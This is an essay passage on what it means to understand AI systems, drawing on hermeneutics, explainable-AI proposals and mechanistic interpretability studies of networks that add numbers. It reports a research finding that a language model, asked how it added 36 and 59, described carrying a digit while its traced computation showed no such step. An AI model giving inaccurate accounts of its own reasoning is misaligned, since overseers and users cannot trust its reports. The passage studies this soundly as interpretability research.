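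According to Liu's *On Scientific Explanation and Understanding* (2024), Dilthey thought, roughly, that one has to relive what an author went through to grasp what he meant. Hans-Georg Gadamer rejected this. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argues that understanding what a person says means reaching an understanding about the subject matter, and that doing so "always includes application". A reader starts with preconceptions, guesses at the sense of the whole from the first pages, and revises the guess when later pages don't fit.

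The least familiar part of this account is application, which Liakos (2022), in *The Recovery of the Fundamental Hermeneutic Problem*, describes as letting a text's meaning bear on one's own situation. Gadamer held that application is part of understanding a text, not a second step taken after the reader has understood it in general. One of his models was legal interpretation. When a judge decides whether an old law about carriages covers electric scooters, she is still working out what the law means. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) takes a similar view, calling understanding a "transformative event" that changes both the interpreter's outlook and the thing she interprets.

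The Italian legal historian Emilio Betti objected that application would "open the door to subjective arbitrariness", since readers could find whatever they liked in a text. Liakos replies that a reader who applies a text properly responds to its claims as well as to her own concerns, even though she has no rule to follow. Gadamer asked readers to be aware of their bias so that they could see where a text contradicted their expectations.

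This works best with long texts. Someone who misreads the first chapter of a novel will probably find by the fifth that her interpretation no longer fits. A heat map or a one-sentence reason for a decision gives a reader much less chance to discover a misreading.

### Making a text one's own

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur thought Dilthey was wrong to oppose explanation to understanding. Ricoeur's essay *What Is a Text?* (1970) discusses Claude Lévi-Strauss's analysis of the Oedipus myth. Lévi-Strauss sorted the episodes into groups, such as those in which people put family ties above everything (Antigone buries her brother) and those in which relatives kill each other (Oedipus kills his father), and compared the groups. Ricoeur accepted this as a genuine explanation, because it shows how the parts of the myth are related without referring to anyone's intentions. But he thought the analysis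 would be sterile if the myth weren't about matters that trouble people, such as birth and death.

For Ricoeur, explanation is therefore a stage between a naive reading and a deeper one. The reader completes the process through what he called appropriation, in which she makes the text her own and comes to understand herself better, or at least differently.

This account is the most compatible with interpretability research of the hermeneutic accounts, since a diagram of a network's parts is similar to Lévi-Strauss's table. It is harder to find a counterpart to the last stage. A reader can relate a myth about a man who kills his father to her own family, but she can't do the same with a group of units that detects curves. It isn't clear that a researcher who can predict what those units will do has anything left to understand.

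The Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leontiev's distinction between meaning and personal sense avoids this difficulty. In *Activity, Consciousness, and Personality* (1975), he described meaning as shared through language and social practice, and personal sense as dependent on an individual's motives. All the older pupils in a school know what an examination mark means and what follows from it, but the mark may be a step towards a profession for one pupil and a way for another to gain standing with the people around him. The distinction doesn't imply that either pupil has misunderstood the mark, or that a teacher with no stake in it understands it less well.

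### Interpretation without understanding

Demichelis (2024) applies this tradition to current systems in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, a short essay on whether machines can interpret. He grants that chatbots interpret, because people now instruct them in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, rather than in code. He argues that people have to interpret the machines in turn. But he holds that understanding goes further than interpretation and needs imagination and feeling, which computers lack, so they interpret without understanding anything.

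His first claim is plausible if "interpret" means producing an answer that depends on settling an ambiguity. Someone who asks for "something light for tonight" may want a recipe or a film, and a chatbot's reply has to suit one or the other. But a spam filter also interprets email in this thin sense. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) compares sorting the outputs of AI systems into right and wrong with asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. That is a good reason for people to use judgement when they assess an output, but it doesn't establish what the program did to produce it.

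Demichelis overstates the second claim when he writes that nobody can determine exactly why a program produced a particular result, so people can only interpret how it works. Anyone with the weights can reproduce the calculation exactly, and people can test many of the shorter descriptions they use in place of the full calculation.

He has a better point about history. He says that explaining a castle means describing the materials and techniques that went into it, while understanding it means grasping why its builders wanted it in that place at that time. He thinks AI models also need a historical reading, and quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's observation that even an algorithm's nonsense tends to follow the pattern of old prejudices. Knowing this kind of history is useful. For example, if a bank's staff once turned away people from certain districts, an auditor has reason to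 check whether a model trained on their decisions does the same.

However, nobody had a reason for giving one particular weight the value 0.37, whereas the builders of the castle chose its site for a reason. History can make sense of the bank and its records and suggest what to look for in the network, but somebody still has to examine the network itself.

Demichelis bases his argument that machines don't understand on imagination and feeling, which he conflates. By imagination he means conceiving of a thing in "multiple and new configurations". This is close to running a mental model, and a machine could in principle pass the same "what if" tests as a person. Demichelis calls machine imagination an impoverished "e-magination", a term he takes from Alberto Romele, but he doesn't describe anything a person could do with real imagination that a machine couldn't do with e-magination.

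So the argument depends on feeling. Demichelis writes that some pupils recite their lessons admirably without understanding them because they lack the feeling that would make them exclaim "Got it!" More probably, like the student with the memorised proof, they don't see how the steps support one another. A teacher wouldn't mark down a pupil who solved every new problem and could justify each line just because he had never had this feeling. Experiments described in a later section show that people also have it when they are wrong. Demichelis adds that the feeling is fertile, since new connections come with it, but noticing a new connection may just as well cause the feeling.

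He asserts without argument that computers cannot feel. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) also treats understanding as an inner grasp of meaning, which may require a subjective point of view. It doubts that AI has reached this grasp but allows that future machines might. It argues that nobody needs to assume such a grasp to explain what AI machines do. If so, neither a machine's good answers nor its mistakes are evidence of whether it understands in this sense, and it is hard to say what would be.

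### Explanations fitted to their users

Other researchers have used the tradition to ask what people need from an explanation. *Subjectivity of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Raikov, 2022) divides explanations into two kinds. The first kind is formal, and a specialist can check it, for instance by tracing the causes of an output through a network layer by layer. The second kind is a matter of sense, and people can assess it only through the user's own interpretation. A user may reject such an explanation because they see the matter differently, and Raikov thinks data alone can't settle the disagreement.

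One of Raikov's examples is the corn borer, a moth that attacks about 250 kinds of plant and can destroy a quarter of a harvest or more. AI systems might help forecast where it will strike. If they can't explain their forecasts, he says, people will trust them less, and using them may not be worthwhile.

Suppose a system's explanation to a grower is that the moths will come because the nights have been warm. She can judge whether this makes sense for her fields, but her judgement doesn't show whether the system used night temperatures. It might have relied on the calendar date instead. Raikov's claim therefore holds for whether an explanation satisfies its user, but not for whether it is faithful to how the system made its prediction, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

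Raikov also recommends involving people in producing the result. In strategic planning, a team breaks a problem down into goals, factors and obstacles, and a computer then models how these interact. The team can't always explain the outcome, but he thinks they should trust it because they controlled the steps. They would know what went into the model, but they might not know how it arrived at its result.

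Bollaert and Coppin's proposal in *Vers l'XAI sémantique* ("towards semantic XAI", 2024) owes more to Dilthey. They divide research on explainable AI (XAI) into waves, though they admit the division is arbitrary. Researchers in the first wave concentrated on algorithms, and those in the second, from about 2018, borrowed ideas from the social sciences about how people give explanations. Bollaert and Coppin want a third wave that starts from the person who receives the explanation and is looking for the meaning of what happened. They argue that understanding depends above all on her ability to make that meaning her own.

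Bollaert and Coppin illustrate this with an invented case. A fishing boat leaves a port outside the European Union, switches off the transponder that reports its position, and seems to meet a pleasure boat at sea at night. An AI system raises an alert for people smuggling. An ordinary explanation would show the operator that the silent transponder counted towards the alert, but she would have to take the "last step" herself and decide whether the silence had any real connection to smuggling. A semantic explanation would also show that the boat was outside the known fishing grounds when it switched off the transponder, and that its route looked like an attempt to avoid coastal radar.

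The second explanation is clearly better for the operator. To produce it, Bollaert and Coppin propose what is broadly a concept bottleneck model, in which experts choose the "semantic features", such as a transponder switched off outside a fishing ground. They report no experiment, so there is no evidence that the model would avoid leakage.

The features also belong to what Leontiev called shared meaning, because every trained operator would read them in much the same way, whatever the alert meant for her own life. Bollaert and Coppin describe adapting explanations to an individual's mental model as an unsolved problem. Their definition of explainable AI leaves out how the system works because, they argue, the operator wants to know why the ships are suspicious rather than how the AI flagged them.

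### Two refused loans

Bollaert and Coppin think a system should be able to explain certain decisions, including those about mortgages. Suppose a bank's model turns down two applicants, Maria and Tom. Each earns €3,000 a month, spends €1,350 a month on existing debts, and has had the same job for twelve years. In identical letters, the bank correctly tells them that their repayments take up 45% of their income and that it would have approved the loan at 40% or less.

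Maria will finish paying for her car in the spring. Her repayments will then fall from €1,350 to €1,200, which is exactly 40%, so for her the letter means a delay of a few months. Tom borrowed to pay for his father's nursing care and will be repaying the money for years. For him, the letter means that he may have lost the house because he looked after his father.

The two letters have the same shared meaning but a different personal sense. Gadamer's account also fits. If Tom could repeat the letter word for word but hadn't noticed that it affected his plans, it would be odd to say he had fully understood it. Personal meaning is part of what people ordinarily call understanding.

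Neither applicant has learned how the model works, though. Let $r$ be the share of income that goes on repayments and $t$ the number of years in the current job. The bank's letter is true of both of these models:

$$\text{Model A approves if } r \le 0.40$$

$$\text{Model B approves if } r \le 0.30 + 0.01 \times \min(t, 10)$$

After ten years in a job, the limit in model B is also 40%. If Tom, who can't reduce his debts, finds a new job that pays €3,600 a month, his repayments fall to 37.5% of his income, and model A approves the loan. In model B, his years in the job go back to zero, the limit drops to 30%, and he is refused again. He can't tell from the letter which model the bank uses, however much personal meaning he finds in it. If the bank used a neural network with hundreds of inputs, he would have far more possibilities to rule out.

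Tom's situation does affect what he wants to know. He needs to find out whether changing jobs would count against him, which Maria may never think to ask. Personal concern can direct people to the part of a model that matters to them, but to get an answer, they or someone else has to run the model with a different input or read its rule.

### Finding meaning in a false explanation

Suppose next that the model in fact refused Tom because a clerk had mistyped his income. Tom believes the letter, moves his father to a cheaper home, pays off part of the debt and applies again. The model refuses him again because of the same error. The letter meant a great deal to Tom, but he misunderstood why the model had refused him.

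An explanation built to convince can work just as well when the system's output is wrong. This is the main objection to treating personal meaning as understanding, and it has practical consequences. Bollaert and Coppin suggest that a system might start by explaining, then switch to convincing if an operator is losing too much time.

A defender can answer that the account concerns what an event means for someone's life, not how the model works, and that Tom was right about some of that meaning. He can't buy the house this year, whatever the reason for the refusal. But he was wrong to think that he lost the house because of his father's care, since that part of the meaning depended on the explanation.

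The reply seems correct to me only in this limited form, since it gives up any claim that people understand a model once they find its explanations meaningful. The defender could instead follow Liakos and insist that an application is proper only if what the bank wrote is true, so a false letter would no longer provide understanding. But Tom would need some way to find out that the letter was false, and reflecting on his own life wouldn't reveal a typing error.

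### Whether anything matters to a machine

Personal meaning may be more relevant to the question of whether machines understand. The American philosopher John Haugeland argued in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He discusses a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off its tail. The farmer later offers to make peace, but the snake refuses because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. Haugeland thought a reader has to draw on her own sense of what it is to lose something to get the point.

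If this was also a prediction about what programs would be able to do with stories, it was wrong, since chatbots now readily state the moral of such a fable. Haugeland's defenders have to distinguish stating the moral from getting the point. They can fairly add that a program that states the moral has nothing to lose. The loan model likewise loses nothing when it wrongly refuses Tom, though the bank loses a customer and Tom loses a house.

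Leontiev's notion of personal sense is a less demanding standard. He held that personal sense comes from the relation between a person's immediate goal and the motive behind it. A program that carries out long tasks may treat the same email as useful for one task and irrelevant to another. This resembles personal sense in its structure, although the motive belongs to whoever set the task. Anyone who denies that the email matters to the program has to appeal to something like Haugeland's caring, and it is much harder to say how to detect that.

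Ordinary speech gives some support to the idea that understanding takes more than competence. Turner gives the example of a mother who says that her daughter does not know what love is. The daughter may use the word correctly, recognise couples who are in love and predict what they will do. Her mother can accept all this and still mean that her daughter hasn't experienced love herself. One could say the same of a chatbot that writes good love poems. But the mother would surely agree that her daughter understands the sentence "he loves her". The example suggests that there is a further kind of understanding, but it doesn't show that the other kinds aren't real understanding.

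In *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) reports three kinds of understanding proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers. A person has explanatory understanding of something if she can explain it. She has use-based understanding if she can use it appropriately, for instance to answer questions or draw inferences. She has phenomenal understanding if she has the subjective experience of understanding.

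The daughter could have all three. She may be certain that she knows what love is, but her mother disputes this. She lacks something closer to experiential understanding, a category Defays adds, which comes from having lived through something. He writes that understanding the word "slippery" partly means having nearly fallen. He thinks that current AI systems lack this kind of understanding because they have no bodies or sensations, though he considers language models strong at inferring and explaining. Some other frameworks for machine understanding also require experience.

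Even experience isn't quite the same as personal meaning. Tom may never have been refused a loan before, but he sees at once what the letter means for him because he cares about his father and wants the house. A machine that had sensations but didn't care what happened next might meet Defays's condition but fail Haugeland's.

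## Two networks that add, seen from the inside

Researchers know more about how two networks add numbers than about how a lesion classifier recognises melanoma. One is a very small network that only adds, and the other is a commercial language model. Addition is useful for comparing the three accounts of understanding because everyone agrees on the right answers and researchers can test a network on every question in a given range.

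### Clock arithmetic

A train that leaves at 9 o'clock and travels for five hours arrives at 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which one adds as usual and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 12. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

A network has no hands to turn, but it can represent an angle by two numbers, the cosine and the sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. These are 0 and −1 for 9 o'clock, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5 o'clock. School trigonometry then gives the position of the sum:

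$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b = (-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$$

The point with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is at 60 degrees. One can find the answer by calculating $\cos(a+b-c)$ for the angle $c$ of every hour on the clock. The result is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock, on the opposite side. The hour with the highest value is the answer.

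### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113 and found that it had learned this method, although nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type used in current language models. Its attention components move information from one position in the input to another. It was trained on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

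The network has more than 200,000 weights, but Nanda and colleagues describe what it does in four steps:

- The network turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of the angles $wa$ and $wb$.
- Its attention components and a layer of 512 units combine these into the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$.
- For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.
- The network does this for several values of $w$ at once and adds up the results.

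The score for each answer is therefore roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

where $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle, and $\alpha_k$ sets how much that circle counts. Nanda and colleagues call the $w_k$ frequencies. The network they studied most closely used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

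The network needs more than one circle because with $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could put a neighbour first. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2, because most of the five circles put neighbouring numbers far apart. The best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested the description by replacing parts of the network with it. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the network's error by 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies, the error fell by 70%.

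The description probably does better than the network because it leaves out clutter that the network contains alongside the trigonometric method. That makes the four steps an idealisation, like the ideal gas law, but here the researchers can measure what the steps leave out. The formula for the scores accounts for 95% of their variation, leaving 5% unexplained.

The description also explained grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy that the researchers had not built into it. Early in training, the network answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on new ones. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100%. From outside, this looks like a sudden insight. Since Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could check at every stage how well it did with only those frequencies and how well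 it did without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built up the trigonometric method, but its results on new questions stayed poor. It then lost the memorised answers, and its test results improved sharply. The researchers attribute this to a penalty on large weights during training, since the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks never showed this sudden improvement without the penalty or something similar.

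### What a person can understand about it

*A Toy Model of Universality*, a later study of related networks, describes the method as "a completely understandable algorithm". This seems right if understanding means putting things into concepts, because the concepts "angle" and "frequency" support predictions. Someone who knows that the network adds angles can work out which answers will score almost as high as the top one and which deletions will do damage. But in Lillicrap and Kording's comparison, addition modulo 113 is closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go, so this success doesn't tell us much about networks that detect melanoma.

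A person can also picture the method and run it in her head, at least in part. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as representing numbers by rotations and combining the rotations, which anyone who can read a clock can imagine. Nobody can mentally follow five circles with 113 positions each, but a person can picture one turning and know that the others work the same way, much as a schema for triangles does not depend on one particular triangle.

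This network's task has almost no personal meaning, since it is hard to think of anyone to whom the sum of 57 and 60 modulo 113 matters. If understanding were always a matter of personal meaning, nobody would understand the best-understood network there is. This suggests that grasping personal meaning is at most one kind of understanding.

The four steps leave out the units that follow no simple formula, and they don't explain why the network learned these five frequencies rather than others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews this work and reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues trained used between three and eight frequencies.

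### The same answers by another method

A network can add correctly, and even place numbers on circles, without adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They called adding angles the Clock and the other method the Pizza.

The Pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. The midpoints of 12 and 2 and of 11 and 3 both lie in the direction of 1 o'clock. All these pairs add to 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by working out which line is closest to the midpoint. The lines divide the face into slices, which explains the name.

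The weakness of the method is that 10 and 4, which also add up to 2, are directly opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines meet. The same is true of 9 and 3, which add up to 12, so the network couldn't tell the two sums apart. The formula for the score shows this:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \times \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. It is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another.

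Zhong and colleagues found the pattern this formula predicts in a network whose attention they held constant. When they examined one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the answers right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. They think the choice of method depends on what a network can easily compute. The Clock has to multiply numbers from the two inputs, and ordinary attention makes this possible. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which simple units can produce. Other networks used several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, or methods without circles.

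Both kinds of network place the numbers in circles, so plotting the numbers isn't enough to tell the methods apart. That takes a "what if" question, such as what happens if a researcher removes all the circles but one. The Pizza network then fails on pairs that are far apart on the remaining circle, and the Clock network doesn't. A person who had learned the wrong method would get every sum right but would mispredict the result of this experiment.

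*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that these different circuits all implement a single abstract algorithm. That may be right, since both methods use circles and score the answers by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. But a description general enough to cover both wouldn't let us predict which pairs cause trouble. Whether someone with only this description understands the network depends on which questions she wants to answer.

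*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the Clock's trigonometry in a network that receives numbers as pictures and generates a picture of the answer. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) applies the idea to training by forcing a network to keep its numbers on a circle, which should let it skip the long period of memorising.

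Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but they seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers concluded that their method was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had analysed these networks with mathematics suited to addition. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 6 is the third power and 5 is the fifth. Multiplying 6 by 5 then amounts to adding their exponents on a clock with six hours, where 3 + 5 = 8 is the same as 2. The second power of 3 leaves 2, and so does 6 × 5 = 30. Ordering the numbers by their exponents instead of their size shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding on a clock.

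This supports Hewitt and colleagues' warning that familiar concepts can hide what a network does. But it counts against their conclusion, because the better concept the researchers needed already existed. Mathematicians had known about these exponents for a very long time.

### Tracing the steps in a language model

A language model is a much harder case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*.

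The researchers first train a replacement for some of the model's layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a layer will output instead of reconstructing the activations that went in. For Haiku, it has 30 million artificial units, which Anthropic calls features, and only a few hundred are active at any one point in the text. In a smaller model the team also studied, the replacement produced the same next word as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts.

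For any single prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make up the difference exactly, and they keep the model's attention as it was. They then draw a graph with a node for each active feature, each word of the prompt, each correction term and each likely output. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1, and the contributions to $t$ add up to its input. The full graph can have millions of arrows. A program keeps the nodes that matter most to the output, which reduces their number about tenfold, and the researchers label the features that are left and sort them into groups by hand.

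Anthropic's researchers built the corrected replacement so that it always gives the same output as the model on that prompt. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph shows the right steps. The researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

### 36 plus 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

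Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like a memorised table in between. Before a unit applies its threshold, its total is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. For any such unit, writing $T$ for the total,

$$T(1,4) + T(2,3) = T(1,3) + T(2,4).$$

If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. A unit that receives the two numbers directly therefore can't respond to every sum of 5 without also responding to a sum of 4 or 6. It can respond to narrower combinations such as "6 plus 9", which later units can put together.

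The interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the estimate of the size remained, but the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. They had set the features to the negative of their normal values, a state that ordinary text may never produce.

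The label "6 plus 9" also fits cases where nobody had looked for addition. The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" made the model give the year as 1998. Because "6 plus 9" fits even these unfamiliar cases, it comes much closer to describing the model than "stripes" did.

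### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before and no step that carried a 1.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights, so its explanation needn't match its method. The graph is incomplete and can't rule out something like carrying elsewhere in the model. One could test the two accounts by replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "0 plus 1". The model should then answer 81 if it carries, since there would be nothing to carry, and 91 if it combines an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 1.

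The model's account of carrying is a good explanation of how to add. A child learning arithmetic can understand it, use it and benefit from it, so it does well as personal meaning. It also uses clear concepts, and the child can work through it in her head. But it isn't faithful to what the model did, and she couldn't tell that from the wording.

### How much the graphs leave out

The two-path explanation is simple enough for a reader to apply to a new problem. For 47 + 38, she would expect one path to estimate a sum around 85 and the other to give a last digit of 5. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does.

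The graphs take the model's attention as given, so they can't show why it moved one piece of information and not another. This sometimes hides everything of interest. When the model is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B", but the graph shows little more than that B came just before the right answer, not how the model picked out 1945. Lindsey and colleagues also leave open how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. The correction terms affect the output too, but nobody can interpret them. And when Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

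Even for addition, features were hard to label correctly. The researchers could plot each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which shows exactly when it responds. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a "6 plus 9" feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse this must be for features related to refusing requests, which can't be plotted this way.

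Labeling programs have the same difficulty. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had a language model group and name the features in graphs for about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups received a name that referred to a step in arithmetic. Most names referred to things like digits or plus signs, yet the groups scored well on standard tests of labels. *ADAG* (2026) applied another automatic method to the open model Llama 3.1 8B and did find groups such as "sums near 42". But this group also tends to be active when the sum is about 140, so its name is too narrow.

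The overall picture of addition doesn't depend on Anthropic's method alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of features in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, including one for the last digit of the sum, and it doesn't use a replacement model.

### When several explanations fit

The Clock and the Pizza belong to different networks. It is more troubling if several explanations fit the same network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to try almost every possible explanation.

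One of the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied computes "exclusive or", so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers isolated every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that leads from the inputs to the output, and tested each one on its own. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.

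An invented unit shows how one activation can support two readings:

| Inputs | Activation | Counting 0.5 as "on" | Counting 0.5 as "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 0.5 counts as "on", the unit computes "or". If it counts as "off", the unit computes "and".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They took two of the 56 formulas for "exclusive or" that a network of this depth could implement, and searched for units whose activations matched the steps of each formula. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each formula, and all had passed an intervention test. The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. It fell when the network had to compute several gates at once, though only up to four gates.

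The large numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Both readings of the unit in the table are true, and a fuller description is that it counts how many inputs are 1. Also, running a circuit alone shows that it could do the job, but not that the whole network relies on it. Nanda and colleagues have a stronger case because they tested the network both without the five frequencies and with only those five. But the 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since interventions are supposed to separate good explanations from bad ones.

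Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from toy networks, but they think anyone who says so should explain why the problem would not occur in them. They found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but predict the same results, and they aren't usually said to misunderstand mechanics because of this. The comparison is fair for explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention, but the Clock and the Pizza predict different results when only one circle is left. When two explanations predict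 different results for an experiment that someone can run, at most one is right about it, and a person who can't say which still has something to understand.

Language models that add are somewhere in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how such models represent numbers and found patterns that fit a set of Clocks, one for the last digit and others for other remainders. Nikankin and colleagues had described the same ability as a "bag of heuristics", rough rules that together pick out the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found features that resemble these heuristics, and they think the features are largely precise and imprecise versions of the Clocks. But some features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit on any circle.

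## What people can do after they receive an explanation

How well someone seems to understand one of the adding networks can depend on the task, such as predicting its sums or predicting the effect of removing a circle. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers describe people's understanding of AI systems in terms of the tasks those people can do. They leave open what understanding ultimately is. They propose this mostly for practical reasons, since an experimenter can't observe a mental representation but can check whether a person predicts an output correctly.

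Speith and colleagues sort these abilities into six groups. Their running example is a program that ranks job applicants, including a woman called April.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The hiring manager can read from the screen that April came tenth. |
| Assessing | April can judge whether the program treated her unfairly. |
| Predicting | A job consultant can tell roughly how the program will rank April. |
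| Intervening | April can rewrite her application to get a better rank, or a developer can make the program fairer. |
| Explaining | An engineer can say which parts of the program produced the ranking and how they interact. |
| Designing | A developer can specify all the parts of a program that ranks applicants accurately and fairly. |

The abilities lower in the table tend to be harder to acquire, but a person can have one of them without those above it. An engineer may be able to explain every step of a ranking of nurses without knowing enough about nursing to tell whether the ranking is sensible. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the developer doesn't specify how the network works. Cammarata and others came much closer to designing one when they built curve detectors by setting the weights by hand.

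Different people also need different abilities. April wants to assess one decision, an auditor has to predict whether the program will stay fair, and a developer who finds that it is unfair has to intervene.

The consultant may predict rankings from long experience without any idea of how the program works. Speith and colleagues accept this objection, and it is one reason to look at more than one ability. So a study that measures only prediction can't show that participants understand the model in any fuller sense.

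*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) makes a simpler distinction between comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Either can be shallow or deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a few lines of code while a counter is above zero. A beginner with shallow comprehension knows that the lines repeat until the counter reaches zero. With deeper comprehension, she sees that the repeated lines lower the counter, and she may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness lets her start the song at 77, and deep enabledness lets her rewrite the program to correct the last verse.

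Buschmeier and colleagues think comprehension and enabledness usually depend on each other, but an explanation can provide one without much of the other. For example, Tom, the loan applicant, comprehended the bank's letter, but it didn't enable him to decide whether to change jobs.

### Feeling that one understands

People often judge an explanation by whether they feel they understand it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how unreliable this feeling is. In their first study, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood a long list of things, including zips, flush toilets and sewing machines. They then wrote detailed explanations of how a few of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they found they couldn't explain the devices nearly as well as they had expected.

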